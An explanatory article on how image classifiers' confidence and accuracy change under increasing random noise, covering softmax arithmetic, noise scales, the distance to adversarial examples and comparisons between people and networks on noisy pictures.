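# How image classifiers respond to increasing random noise: confidence, accuracy and the distance to adversarial examples

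## Noise strength, classifier confidence and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "frog" or "lorry", along with a probability for every category it has learned. Cameras, microscopes and scanners produce grainy pictures, so researchers test classifiers by adding increasing amounts of random noise. As the noise grows, the classifier labels fewer pictures correctly. The probability it gives the correct category also falls, sometimes while the label is still right. Other researchers look for adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture that an attacker chooses to make the classifier name the wrong object. These changes are often too small for a person to notice. Random noise usually has to be far larger to cause the same mistake. The experiments described here concern both kinds of failure and how much measuring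 one reveals about the other.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture has three numbers for each pixel, the strengths of red, green and blue, and most experiments put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The input dimension, n, is the count of these numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet is a far larger collection, and its best-known version has 1,000 classes. Classifiers trained on it commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 150,528.

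Nearly all the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A network passes the n values through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training sets the weights. The last layer outputs one number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The class with the largest logit is the predicted label.

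Logits are not yet probabilities. The standard conversion is the softmax formula, which *Slice or the Whole Pie?* (2025) gives in its usual form:

probability of a class = exp(logit of that class) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a three-class network receives a photograph of a dog and produces logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "fox". Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 171.2, gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The correct class's logit lead over a rival is its logit minus the rival's. Here "dog" leads "wolf" by 2, which makes it exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. The label is correct as long as every such lead is positive,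 however small.

### Confidence in what?

A report that a classifier's "confidence" fell under noise can refer to more than one number. The top label is the class with the highest probability, and accuracy is the share of pictures for which that label is right. The top-label probability is the probability of that class, whether or not it is the true one. It is a common measure of confidence because it is always available when a system is in use. Correct-class confidence is the probability of the true class, wherever that class ranks. It can be computed only when the true class is known, as it is in experiments on labelled pictures.

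Correct-class confidence can easily stay the same while the label and the top-label probability change. Suppose a classifier assigns a noisy photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.40 for "dog", 0.33 for "wolf" and 0.27 for "fox". The label is right, and the correct-class and top-label probabilities are both 0.40. If some probability then moves from "fox" to "wolf", making the three values 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the label becomes wrong and the top-label probability rises to 0.55, while correct-class confidence is still 0.40.

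In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) worked out what the probability a classifier gives the correct class implies about its predicted label. If this probability is above 1/2, the label must be right, because the other classes share less than half the probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the label must be wrong, because the average over all classes is 1/K and some other class must be above it. Between those limits, the label can be right or wrong. This uncertain range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes and from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000, so a network with 1,000 classes could in principle name an object correctly while giving it a probability barely above 0.001.

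Pictures rarely land in that range in the case that Corbière and colleagues plotted, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that networks of this kind are overconfident and put nearly all the probability on one class. But the pictures there were clean, and the argument does not carry over to noisy ones.

The probability of the true class is easy to confuse with the top-label probability, which is the probability of the class the network picks, even when a paper defines which one it means. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) defines confidence as the probability of the true class. The study trained four networks to tell malaria-infected blood cells from healthy ones, then added noise to 100 images that the networks had classified correctly. At the strongest Gaussian noise, it reports an accuracy of 0.570 and a mean confidence of 0.826 for one network, a vision transformer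 (a design that processes an image as a set of patches). With two classes, the true class has a probability of at most 1 when the network is right and at most 0.5 when it is wrong, so the mean can be no higher than 0.570 + 0.430 × 0.5 = 0.785. The reported 0.826 is therefore probably the mean top-label probability, which can be that high. The difference matters because top-label probability can stay high even as a network makes more mistakes, so it can hide a loss of accuracy that the probability of the true class would reveal. Whether either probability matches the actual rate of correct answers, known as calibration, is a separate question.

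### Gaussian noise and the problem of scale

A program adds Gaussian noise to a picture by drawing an independent random number for each of the n pixel values from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and adding it to that value. The strength of the noise is the standard deviation of that distribution, σ (sigma). About two thirds of the changes are smaller than σ in magnitude, and about 95% are smaller than 2σ.

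The same experiments also use uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Uniform noise draws each random number from a fixed interval around zero, with all values equally likely. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses it to model the rounding of pixel values. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random few pixels fully black or fully white and leaves the rest unchanged.

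A value of σ can only be interpreted if its scale is known. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a σ of 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale becomes 25.5 on that scale. Papers use both scales, often without saying which. *EMFE* (Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), which also classifies blood cells for malaria, tests Gaussian noise with σ of 5 and 15. The paper gives no scale, but its program keeps colour values between 0 and 255, so the noise is presumably about 0.02 and 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale. Kanamugire and Djoumessi go from 0.02 to 0.50. Their strongest noise is therefore probably more than eight times as strong as that in *EMFE*, even though 0.50 is a smaller number than 15.

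Standardisation causes a less obvious confusion about noise strength. Before a picture enters a network, most programs subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a typical spread. Debian's *transforms.rst*, a documentation file for the image library torchvision, gives the usual divisors for ImageNet as 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Dividing by 0.225 stretches the scale more than fourfold, so noise with a σ of 0.1 added after this step amounts to about 0.023 on the original 0 to 1 scale, or less than 6 on the 0 to 255 scale. Kanamugire and Djoumessi standardise their pictures in this way but do not specify whether they add the noise before or after, so their strongest setting could be half the pixel range or about a ninth of it.

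σ does not always refer to pixels. *Slice or the Whole Pie?* adds Gaussian noise to the logits to deliberately make a model less accurate, and that σ cannot be converted into a pixel value. Even with an agreed benchmark such as ImageNet-C, which fixes five levels of Gaussian noise, it helps to check where the program adds the noise.

| σ on the 0 to 1 scale | Same noise on the 0 to 255 scale | Same noise after standardisation | Typical length, 32 × 32 colour | Typical length, 224 × 224 colour |
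|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1 | about 0.09 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | about 0.44 | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| 0.50 | 127.5 | about 2.2 | 27.7 | 194 |

The lengths in the last two columns are for noise at full strength. In practice, programs often reduce the noise by clipping pixel values to the range a screen can show. For example, a pixel value of 0.95 plus random noise of 0.12 gives 1.07, which the program sets back to 1. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has a ready-made function called *GaussianNoise* that adds noise to images on the 0 to 1 scale. Its default σ is 0.1, and it clips unless the user turns clipping off.

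At low σ, clipping hardly affects mid-range pixel values. A mid-grey value of 0.5 is five standard deviations from either limit when σ is 0.1, but only one when σ is 0.5, and clipping then cuts short nearly a third of the changes. Very dark and very bright pixels are affected at any σ. A fully black value can only increase, so clipping cancels half of the changes and makes black areas slightly lighter on average. Clipped noise is therefore a little weaker than unclipped noise with the same σ, and not quite Gaussian.

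### How far noise moves a picture

The sizes of random noise and adversarial perturbations are usually compared by Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ has almost the same length every time it is drawn. The squared change to each pixel value averages σ², so the squares for all n pixel values add up to about nσ², and the length is about σ√n.

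For an image with 3,072 values, √n is 55.4, so noise with a σ of 0.1 has a length of about 5.5. For an image with 150,528 values, √n is 388, and the same σ gives a length of about 39. The noise is longer in the larger image only because there are more pixels, since its strength at each pixel is the same.

The length of the noise varies little, even though each value is random, because large and small changes average out over thousands of values. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7σ, whatever the size of the picture, so at a σ of 0.1 the noise typically moves a 32 by 32 picture by 5.5, give or take 0.07. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe this geometrically in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If each picture is a point in a space with n dimensions, most noisy copies of it lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n centred on the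 clean picture, and hardly any lie near the centre.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied clipped Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.01 to CIFAR-10 pictures. The median distance between the clean and noisy pictures was 2.65, and the maximum was 2.76. When they rotated photographs of natural and urban scenes by two degrees, the median distance was 50.0 and the maximum was 89.2.

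The value 2.65 does not match the formula, which gives 0.55 for a 32 by 32 picture and 3.9 for a 224 by 224 one. The values differ because Kalita and Singh added the noise to the small pictures, then enlarged them to 224 by 224 and measured the distance at that size. Enlargement copies each random change across many pixels, which increases the distance, but blending between neighbouring pixels presumably reduces it somewhat.

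### The nearest error

A classifier divides the same n-dimensional space into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between the regions, where the two largest logits are equal. Kalita and Singh prove that the label can change only if the top logit falls, or a rival's rises, by enough in total to close the gap between them. This requires the logit vector to move a distance of at least the top class's lead divided by √2. In the dog example the lead is 2, so the vector would have to move by at least 1.41.

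That condition concerns only the logits. The distance a picture must move in pixel space to shift the logits that much depends heavily on the kind of change. In Kalita and Singh's tests, brightening CIFAR-10 pictures by a tenth moved them 19.1 on average and changed 2.8% of the labels, while Gaussian noise moved them only 2.6 and changed 6.1%.

Franceschi and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change, in any direction, that alters the label. The term is also commonly used for any small change that an attacker finds by search, even if a smaller one exists. Here, the adversarial distance is the Euclidean length of the smallest change, which is the distance from the picture to the decision boundary. For a picture that the classifier labels correctly, this is the distance to the nearest error.

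Ford and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image for a large network, so they estimate it with an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's loss, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back within a set distance of the original if the step went too far, and repeats. If it finds a misclassified image at distance 0.3, the nearest one could still be closer, so the attack gives an upper bound on the distance.

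Ford and colleagues tested a network on one CIFAR-10 image using both Gaussian noise and an adversarial attack. For an image of that size, noise with a σ of 0.04 has a typical length of 2.22, and the network mislabeled only 0.21% of the noisy copies as "frog". The attack found an error at a distance of 0.159 from the original image, about one-fourteenth of the noise's typical length.

The noise error rate is the share of noisy copies of a picture that the classifier gets wrong at a given σ, assuming that noise never changes what the picture really shows. The adversarial distance is the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, so it depends on a single point. These definitions do not imply a fixed relationship between the two measurements. If a classifier's errors formed a thin sliver that reached almost to the clean picture, the adversarial distance would be small, but random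 noise would almost never land in the sliver. If the errors filled everything beyond a nearly flat boundary, the noise error rate would determine how far away the boundary is. Trained networks might resemble either case or neither, and only experiments can settle how much a classifier's behaviour under random noise reveals about its nearest error.

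## Confidence that collapses while the label stays correct: measured curves and the arithmetic behind them

Noise can shrink the correct class's lead for some time before another class overtakes it, and accuracy does not change until then. Researchers record confidence and accuracy together as σ grows to measure how far confidence falls before that happens.

### Malaria cells and a nudity detector

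Kanamugire and Djoumessi recorded confidence and accuracy for their four malaria networks. Three of them, ResNet-18, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to pick out edges, colours and shapes. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer. The test used only pictures of cells that the networks had classified correctly, 50 infected and 50 healthy, so accuracy starts at 100% and each picture counts for one percentage point.

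| Gaussian σ | ResNet-18: accuracy / confidence | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 97.5% | 100% / 97.4% | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 97.1% |
| 0.10 | 90% / 90.2% | 95% / 91.5% | 98% / 91.0% | 92% / 89.8% |
| 0.35 | 82% / 86.0% | 75% / 78.6% | 59% / 67.8% | 78% / 77.9% |
| 0.50 | 73% / 85.4% | 70% / 73.7% | 51% / 68.7% | 57% / 82.6% |

At a σ of 0.10, EfficientNet-B0 came closest to losing confidence while its labels stayed correct. It still classified 98 of the 100 cells correctly, but its mean confidence fell by 5.5 points. ResNet-18 classified ten fewer correctly than it did without noise, and its confidence fell by only 7.3 points. With 100 pictures, chance can easily shift an accuracy near 90% by three points, so small gaps between the networks mean little. At a σ of 0.35 and above, accuracy fell further than confidence in all four networks, although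 according to the paper's abstract, confidence degrades faster.

ResNet-18's confidence was 0.975 without noise and 0.901, 0.900, 0.902, 0.875, 0.860 and 0.854 at the six noise levels from 0.02 to 0.50. More than half of the total fall occurred at the faintest level. Noise at that level also changed some labels, and even MobileNetV3, the best of the four classifiers there, fell to 96% accuracy.

The vision transformer's impossible 0.826 suggests that these confidences are top-label probabilities. But the top label's probability is also the correct label's whenever every label is right, as in several rows of the study's salt-and-pepper test. With 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels corrupted, ResNet-18 kept all 100 labels while its confidence fell from 97.5% to 96.9%, 95.3% and 93.4%. EfficientNet-B0 also had all 100 right at 5%, but its confidence fell from 96.5% to 87.0%. For a single picture with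 those two probabilities, the correct label's lead would have dropped from 3.3 logits to 1.9. This is the study's clearest case of confidence falling while the labels stay correct, though the noise is salt-and-pepper, not Gaussian.

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured a much steeper fall. They used NudeNet, a program that detects nudity and returns a score between 0 and 1, to help remove nudity from generated pictures. To test NudeNet itself, they added Gaussian noise to generated pictures. Its mean score was 0.77 on clean pictures, 0.68 at a σ of 0.05, 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. Each increase in noise lowered the score by more than the last. There are no matching accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether NudeNet's decisions stayed correct as the scores fell.

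A further test suggests that the noisy scores still carried information, presumably because NudeNet still ranked pictures better than chance even with its mean score down to 0.25. Komaei Koma and colleagues used the noisy scores to steer the removal, then used a separate detector to count the failures among 4,000 generated pictures. One removal method, ESD, left 510 failures without NudeNet's guidance, 201 with clean guidance and 308 with guidance at a σ of 0.15.

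### Single photographs

The most useful measurement would give the true-class probability for one ImageNet photograph at several values of σ while the label stays correct. Published tables of this kind are hard to find, but *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) comes closest. It tests AlexNet, an early eight-layer ImageNet network, on photographs with increasing blur or Gaussian noise, and prints the label and confidence for a few examples. It reports that confidence "drops significantly" as the distortion grows, even where the label stays correct.

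Other photographs lose their correct label with very little noise. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows a Persian cat that a network classified correctly until added Gaussian noise changed the label to chow-chow, a breed of dog. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 50, which on the 0 to 255 scale would be a σ of about 7, or 0.028 on the 0 to 1 scale. Softmax confidence can also stay high as distortions such as Gaussian noise increase, which is why *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) proposes a replacement for it.

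### A thousand rivals

The number of classes makes a large difference to how far confidence can fall behind a correct label. Suppose the correct class has the same lead over every rival. The softmax formula then reduces to:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + number of rivals × exp(−lead))

| Lead over every rival | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 96% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 75% |
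| 6 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 29% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% | 0.7% |

The label is correct in every cell of this table. With 1,000 classes and a lead of 6, the correct class is about 400 times as probable as any other single class. The other 999 classes have only 0.07% each, but together they have 71%. Cutting the lead from 10 to 4 lowers confidence from 96% to 5%, even though every other class remains far less probable than the correct one.

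With two classes, if confidence in the correct class is below one half, the label is always wrong. The malaria networks therefore could not have labelled a cell correctly with 29% confidence at any noise level.

Equal leads are an extreme case. In a real photograph of a dog, a few other breeds may score close to the top class, while classes such as lorries and teapots score far lower and add almost nothing to the sum. For a given lead over the closest rival, confidence is lowest when all the other classes are just as close, so the 1,000-class column gives the minimum confidence for each lead. For example, a network with a lead of 6 over its nearest rival has a confidence of at least 29%.

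### Fluctuating rivals

Noise can lower confidence even if it leaves the average lead over every rival unchanged. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 classes, a lead of 8 over every rival gives a confidence of 75%. Noise then shifts each rival's logit by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

The shifts average out to zero in the logits, but they raise the rivals' combined probability because softmax uses exponentials. A rise of 2 multiplies a rival's exponential by 7.4, while a fall of 2 divides it by 7.4. These two multipliers average about 3.8, so the rise adds far more than the fall removes. For normally distributed shifts with standard deviation s, the average multiplier is exp(s²/2), which has the same effect as shrinking every lead by s²/2. Here that is 2 logits, so a lead of 8 acts like a lead of 6, and confidence drops to about 29%.

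The label is much less likely to change. It changes only if a rival rises by more than 8, or four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 draws for any given rival. With 999 rivals, at least one rises that far in about 3% of noisy copies. In a typical copy, the rival that rises most gains about 6.5 and is still 1.5 behind.

Much of this depends on the rival logits moving independently. If all 999 rose and fell together, confidence would be 29% in a copy where they rose by 2 and 96% in one where they fell by 2. The average would be about two thirds, and the label would almost never change. Real logits probably behave in a way somewhere between independent and shared movement, since similar classes respond to similar features.

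Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, fitted a model of this kind to real networks. They take one fixed picture, add Gaussian noise to it many times, and treat each logit as its clean value plus a random part that the noise causes. For one network, the variance of the lead over a rival is then:

variance of lead = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

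Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the correct class's logit and the rival's, and ρ is the correlation between the two logits. When the logits move together, the correct class's lead changes little. Horváth and colleagues fitted the model to up to 50 ResNet20 networks at σ = 0.25 and found that normal distributions described the logits well.

They also averaged the logits of several networks that differed only in their random training seed. Averaging leaves the expected lead unchanged but reduces the fluctuations. With k networks, the variance falls to (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k of its original value, where ζ measures how strongly the fluctuations of different networks agree. In the illustration above, ten networks with a ζ of 0.5 would cut the variance from 4 to 2.2 and raise confidence from 29% to about 50%. In their experiments, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks scored 5% to 21% higher than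 their best member on a robustness measure that depends on how consistently a classifier labels noisy copies of an image. This is good evidence that fluctuations matter, although averaging also evens out differences between the networks that are unrelated to noise.

The model has two weaknesses as an account of ordinary classifiers. It assumes that the noise has no average effect on any logit, which would follow if the network behaved like a linear function near the picture. The networks had also trained on noisy pictures, so they were better prepared for noise than most. In addition, the 3% in the illustration depends entirely on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Horváth and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds for any distribution, but with 999 rivals, a lead of 8 and a variance of 4, its lower bound on the probability that the label survives is about −61, which is useless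 because a probability can't be negative.

*Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) plots output fluctuations for a single image, a handwritten "6" from the MNIST digit dataset. The noise is in the network's computations, not in the pixels. As it grew, the ten output probabilities spread out, and an ordinary network began to confuse the "6" mainly with the similar digit "8", so the nine wrong digits were far from equally likely. A network trained with such noise kept favouring "6".

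### A shrinking lead

Noise can also reduce the correct class's lead on average, because networks are not linear. Many, including AlexNet, follow each layer of filters with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the clean input to a ReLU is 0, its output is 0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that input makes it positive half the time and raises the average output to about 0.4. Noise that averages zero in the pixels therefore produces a consistent shift inside the network. This shift alters the features that later layers receive, so the lead can shrink in nearly every noisy copy instead of only in some.

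*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares the internal features of several networks with and without Gaussian noise, at σ from 0.01 to 0.10. The similarity between clean and noisy features declined gradually in every layer tested, least in the middle layers and most in the last, though it generally stayed above 0.6. The paper attributes this to noise building up as it passes through more operations. The network computes its logits from the features near the output, which noise changes most. But a drop in similarity could come from random scatter as easily as from a steady shift.

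Borkar and Karam tested whether altered features cause a network's loss of accuracy on distorted pictures. They replaced the output of one filter at a time with its output for the clean picture, and ranked the filters by how much accuracy this restored. In AlexNet, restoring the clean outputs of the top-ranked half of the filters in any one layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. The filters most vulnerable to Gaussian noise were a mix of colour and edge detectors.

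They then attached small trained units to the worst filters to correct their outputs without access to the clean picture, and this also made the networks more accurate. A trained unit can only undo damage that is predictable from the noisy output, so the improvement suggests a steady shift, though not conclusively, because such a unit could also smooth out random noise across neighbouring positions.

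*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives more direct evidence for a shrinking lead. Across several datasets and kinds of change, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 0.1% each for 1,000 equally common classes. As the output approaches these equal probabilities, the leads shrink, but the order of the classes need not change. With 1,000 classes, if all the leads shrink from 10 to 6, confidence falls from 96% to 29% and the label stays the same.

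The drift does not always end in an even spread across classes. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) reports that VGG19, another ImageNet network, classified a picture of pure random noise as "tennis ball". If noise pushes photographs towards one class, that class will eventually become the predicted label.

The two effects could be separated by adding many draws of noise at the same σ to one picture and averaging the logit leads. If the average lead matches the clean one while confidence falls, fluctuations are responsible. A drop in the average lead would mean that the noise is altering the features in a consistent way. Horváth and colleagues had the logits for this test, but used them to estimate the size of the fluctuations and assumed the average effect was zero.

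### The shape of the curve

A classifier's confidence in a picture's label can stay flat over a wide range of noise and then fall quickly, partly because large changes in the logits barely move a probability near 1. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a network assigned a probability of 99.9995% to the correct class of a clean picture. If a single rival class held the rest, the correct class's logit would be 12.2 higher than the rival's. That lead could shrink by 7.6 before confidence fell to 99%, and losing the remaining 4.6 would bring confidence down to 50%. When many misclassified noisy copies of the same picture were averaged, the network gave the resulting image the wrong label with a probability of only 55.3%, so the averaged image was barely across the decision boundary.

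Fluctuations add to the effect. If their standard deviation s grows in proportion to σ, doubling the noise quadruples the loss of s²/2. In the 1,000-class illustration, confidence falls from 75% to 64% when s is 1, 49% when s is 1.5 and 29% when s is 2. Noise changes the label in 3% of copies when s is 2, about half when s is 2.5 and 98% when s is 3.

Curves averaged over many pictures look gentler than this because each picture's confidence falls at a different σ. Suppose ten pictures each stay at 95% up to some level of noise and then drop straight to 5%, the first at a σ of 0.05, the second at 0.10 and so on up to 0.50. Each drop lowers the average by 9 points, so the averaged curve falls almost evenly from 95% to 5%, even though every picture dropped all at once. Similarly, NudeNet's mean score of 0.51 could come from pictures that all scored about 0.5 or from a mixture of high and low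 scores.

Sun and Lampert avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions of top-label confidence. Their test sorts the confidences from a new batch of pictures and finds the largest gap between the batch's cumulative distribution and the one from normal operation. With 1,000 pictures and a false alarm rate of 1%, a gap of about 0.05 raises a warning. The test works without the true labels. They report that in experiments with various networks on ImageNet and two other datasets, it reliably detected pictures that differed from those in normal operation.

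Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, summarise whole curves with a formula. They do not fit confidence itself. For each σ, they find the level that a network's prediction error stays below in 95% of noise draws, and divide it by the error without noise. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect answer, averaged over the data. They fit the result with a Gompertz function, a lopsided S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

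relative error = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The constants d and a are the lower and upper limits, b sets the steepness, and c is the σ at which the error rises fastest. Levene and Harris also mark a "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before the steep part. They interpret the flat start as a range in which the network is nearly linear, and the final plateau as the range in which its predictions are no longer useful.

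For 1,000 MNIST digits, the fit is very close. The relative error doubles at a σ of 0.15, the knee is at 0.19 and the steepest rise is at 0.40. Levene and Harris multiply σ by each input's own spread, so these values are not on the usual pixel scale. The upper limit is about 31 times the original Brier score of 0.0137, or 0.43. This might mean that the predictions have become almost uniform, since a network that gave each of the ten digits 10% would score 0.45. A score of 0.43 could also come from a network that was fully confident every time and wrong on 43% of the digits.

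Confidence can start to drop before the knee in such a curve. With two classes, the Brier score of one picture is (1 − confidence)², so a fall in confidence from 100% to 90% adds 0.01, while a fall from 50% to 40% adds 0.11. Squaring therefore makes the start of the curve look flatter than the drop in confidence. Not every curve starts flat, however. On a set of breast cancer measurements with noise in every input, Levene and Harris found the knee at a σ of zero, with the error rising as soon as noise was added.

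## People and neural networks looking at the same noisy pictures

A classifier may get a noisy picture wrong because the noise has left too little information to recognise the object, or because the classifier fails to use the information that remains. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures to people, since a picture that people can still recognise must contain enough information. In two such comparisons from 2017, people were much more accurate than the networks. The best networks have since overtaken people in accuracy, at least when people see each picture only briefly, but people and networks still tend to get different pictures wrong.

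### Ten breeds of dog

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked people and networks to tell apart ten breeds of dog, including the border collie, the dalmatian and the miniature poodle. They chose closely related classes to make the task hard. They recruited 15 people online and discarded the results of one who named only 8% of the clean pictures correctly. Participants first looked through 250 labelled examples, and they could study each test picture for as long as they liked. Participants correctly identified an average of 92.9% of the clean pictures and typically took about six seconds on each.

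Dodge and Karam used five strengths of Gaussian noise, with σ from 40 to 200. They don't state the pixel scale, but values this large only make sense on a scale of 0 to 255, so they equal about 0.16 to 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 1. They went this high because people in preliminary tests still did well at a σ of 100, or 0.39.

Dodge and Karam tested three convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet: VGG16, Inception version 3 and the 50-layer ResNet. They gave each network a new final layer for the ten breeds and trained that layer on the clean examples. They also fine-tuned the networks, or continued their training, on batches that were half clean and half noisy.

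Networks and people were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but people did much better than all three networks under noise. Fine-tuning made the networks more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than people. The networks had more trouble with noise than with blur, while people had more trouble with blur.

Dodge and Karam then counted how often people and networks confused each breed with each of the others. The two sets of counts showed little correlation. At weak noise, people made too few mistakes for a meaningful comparison, but the correlation was also low at strong noise.

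The testing procedure may have widened the gap in accuracy at the weaker noise levels. Dodge and Karam showed each picture first with the strongest noise. If the viewer answered correctly, they assumed the viewer would also recognise all the cleaner versions; if not, they showed the picture again later with less noise. A person who guessed at random would score 10% at the strongest level but about 41% at the weakest, because a lucky guess at any level counts for all the cleaner ones. A network that answers "dalmatian" every time gains nothing from further tries. The procedure can't explain the gap at the strongest level, where everyone had only one try.

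### A fifth of a second

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, gave people far less time. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and followed it immediately with a mask, a strong random pattern that interrupts further processing. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The short display and the mask were meant to limit feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the tested networks lack because they pass information only once from input to output. Five people each judged 1,280 pictures in the noise experiment.

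The noise was uniform, ranging from −w to w. Its standard deviation is w divided by √3, so a w of 0.35 corresponds to a σ of about 0.20. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast of the greyscale photographs to 30% before adding the noise, which kept pixel values within range up to a w of 0.35. Lower contrast also makes the noise more damaging, because the differences between light and dark areas shrink while the noise doesn't. Relative to the picture, a σ of 0.20 at 30% contrast is as strong as a σ of 0.67 at full contrast.

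| Viewer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.10 | w at about 46% accuracy | w at about 17% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Geirhos and colleagues also estimated the noise level at which each viewer's accuracy fell to 50%. They published these levels as example pictures, but the noise widths (w) they give for about 46% accuracy should be close. Judging by those widths, people tolerated 3.5 times as much noise as VGG-16 and almost six times as much as AlexNet. VGG-16 was more accurate than people on pictures without noise, so its accuracy didn't collapse at a w of 0.10 because it was a weaker network overall.

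### Answers that pile up in one category

As the noise grew, the networks gave the same few answers more and more often. At a w of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. Dodge and Karam's networks similarly put most of the noisiest pictures into one or two breeds, though fine-tuning reduced the problem.

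The format of the answers could have caused some of this. The networks had learned 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and the 2017 experiment chose the category containing the single most probable relevant class. Suppose noise leads a network to give 100 breeds a probability of 0.9% each and one kind of bottle 5%. The answer would be "bottle", even though the breeds add up to 90%.

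Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, removed this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the classes in each category. ResNet-152, a much deeper network than those in the earlier test, still answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise. They also flattened the probabilities of a ResNet-50 and sampled its answers from them. This spread the answers out, but when they were as varied as people's at a w of 0.10, the network's accuracy was below 10%, compared with 75% for people. The concentration of answers in one category therefore seems to come more from the network's response to noise than from how the researchers read its answers.

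In the 2017 test by Geirhos and colleagues, the category each network chose most often varied between networks and between kinds of distortion. It did not match the training data's class frequencies, so the test did not show the drift towards them that *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* reported. In the 2018 study, all three networks became more confident again at some of the higher levels of uniform noise. Their answers there were wrong, and their probabilities were concentrated on fewer of the 1,000 classes instead of spread evenly.

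### The networks catch up

A network can become very good at recognising noisy pictures by training on them. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on pictures with one kind of distortion. Every network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on, including uniform noise.

This seems to contradict Dodge and Karam, whose fine-tuned networks never reached human accuracy. Training set size may explain part of the difference, since Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on 250 pictures and Geirhos and colleagues trained on roughly a quarter of a million. The human tasks also differed. Dodge and Karam gave people unlimited time to tell ten dog breeds apart, while Geirhos and colleagues gave them 200 milliseconds to tell broader categories apart, such as dogs and cars. Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered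 most.

Later networks overtook people even though the networks had no special training on the test noise. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, again with a viewing time of 200 milliseconds. The leading networks were more accurate than people on 12 of these sets, including the one with uniform noise. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The standard ImageNet networks had trained on about a million pictures, and the strongest networks on between 14 million and 940 million. Some of the strongest networks had an ordinary ResNet design.

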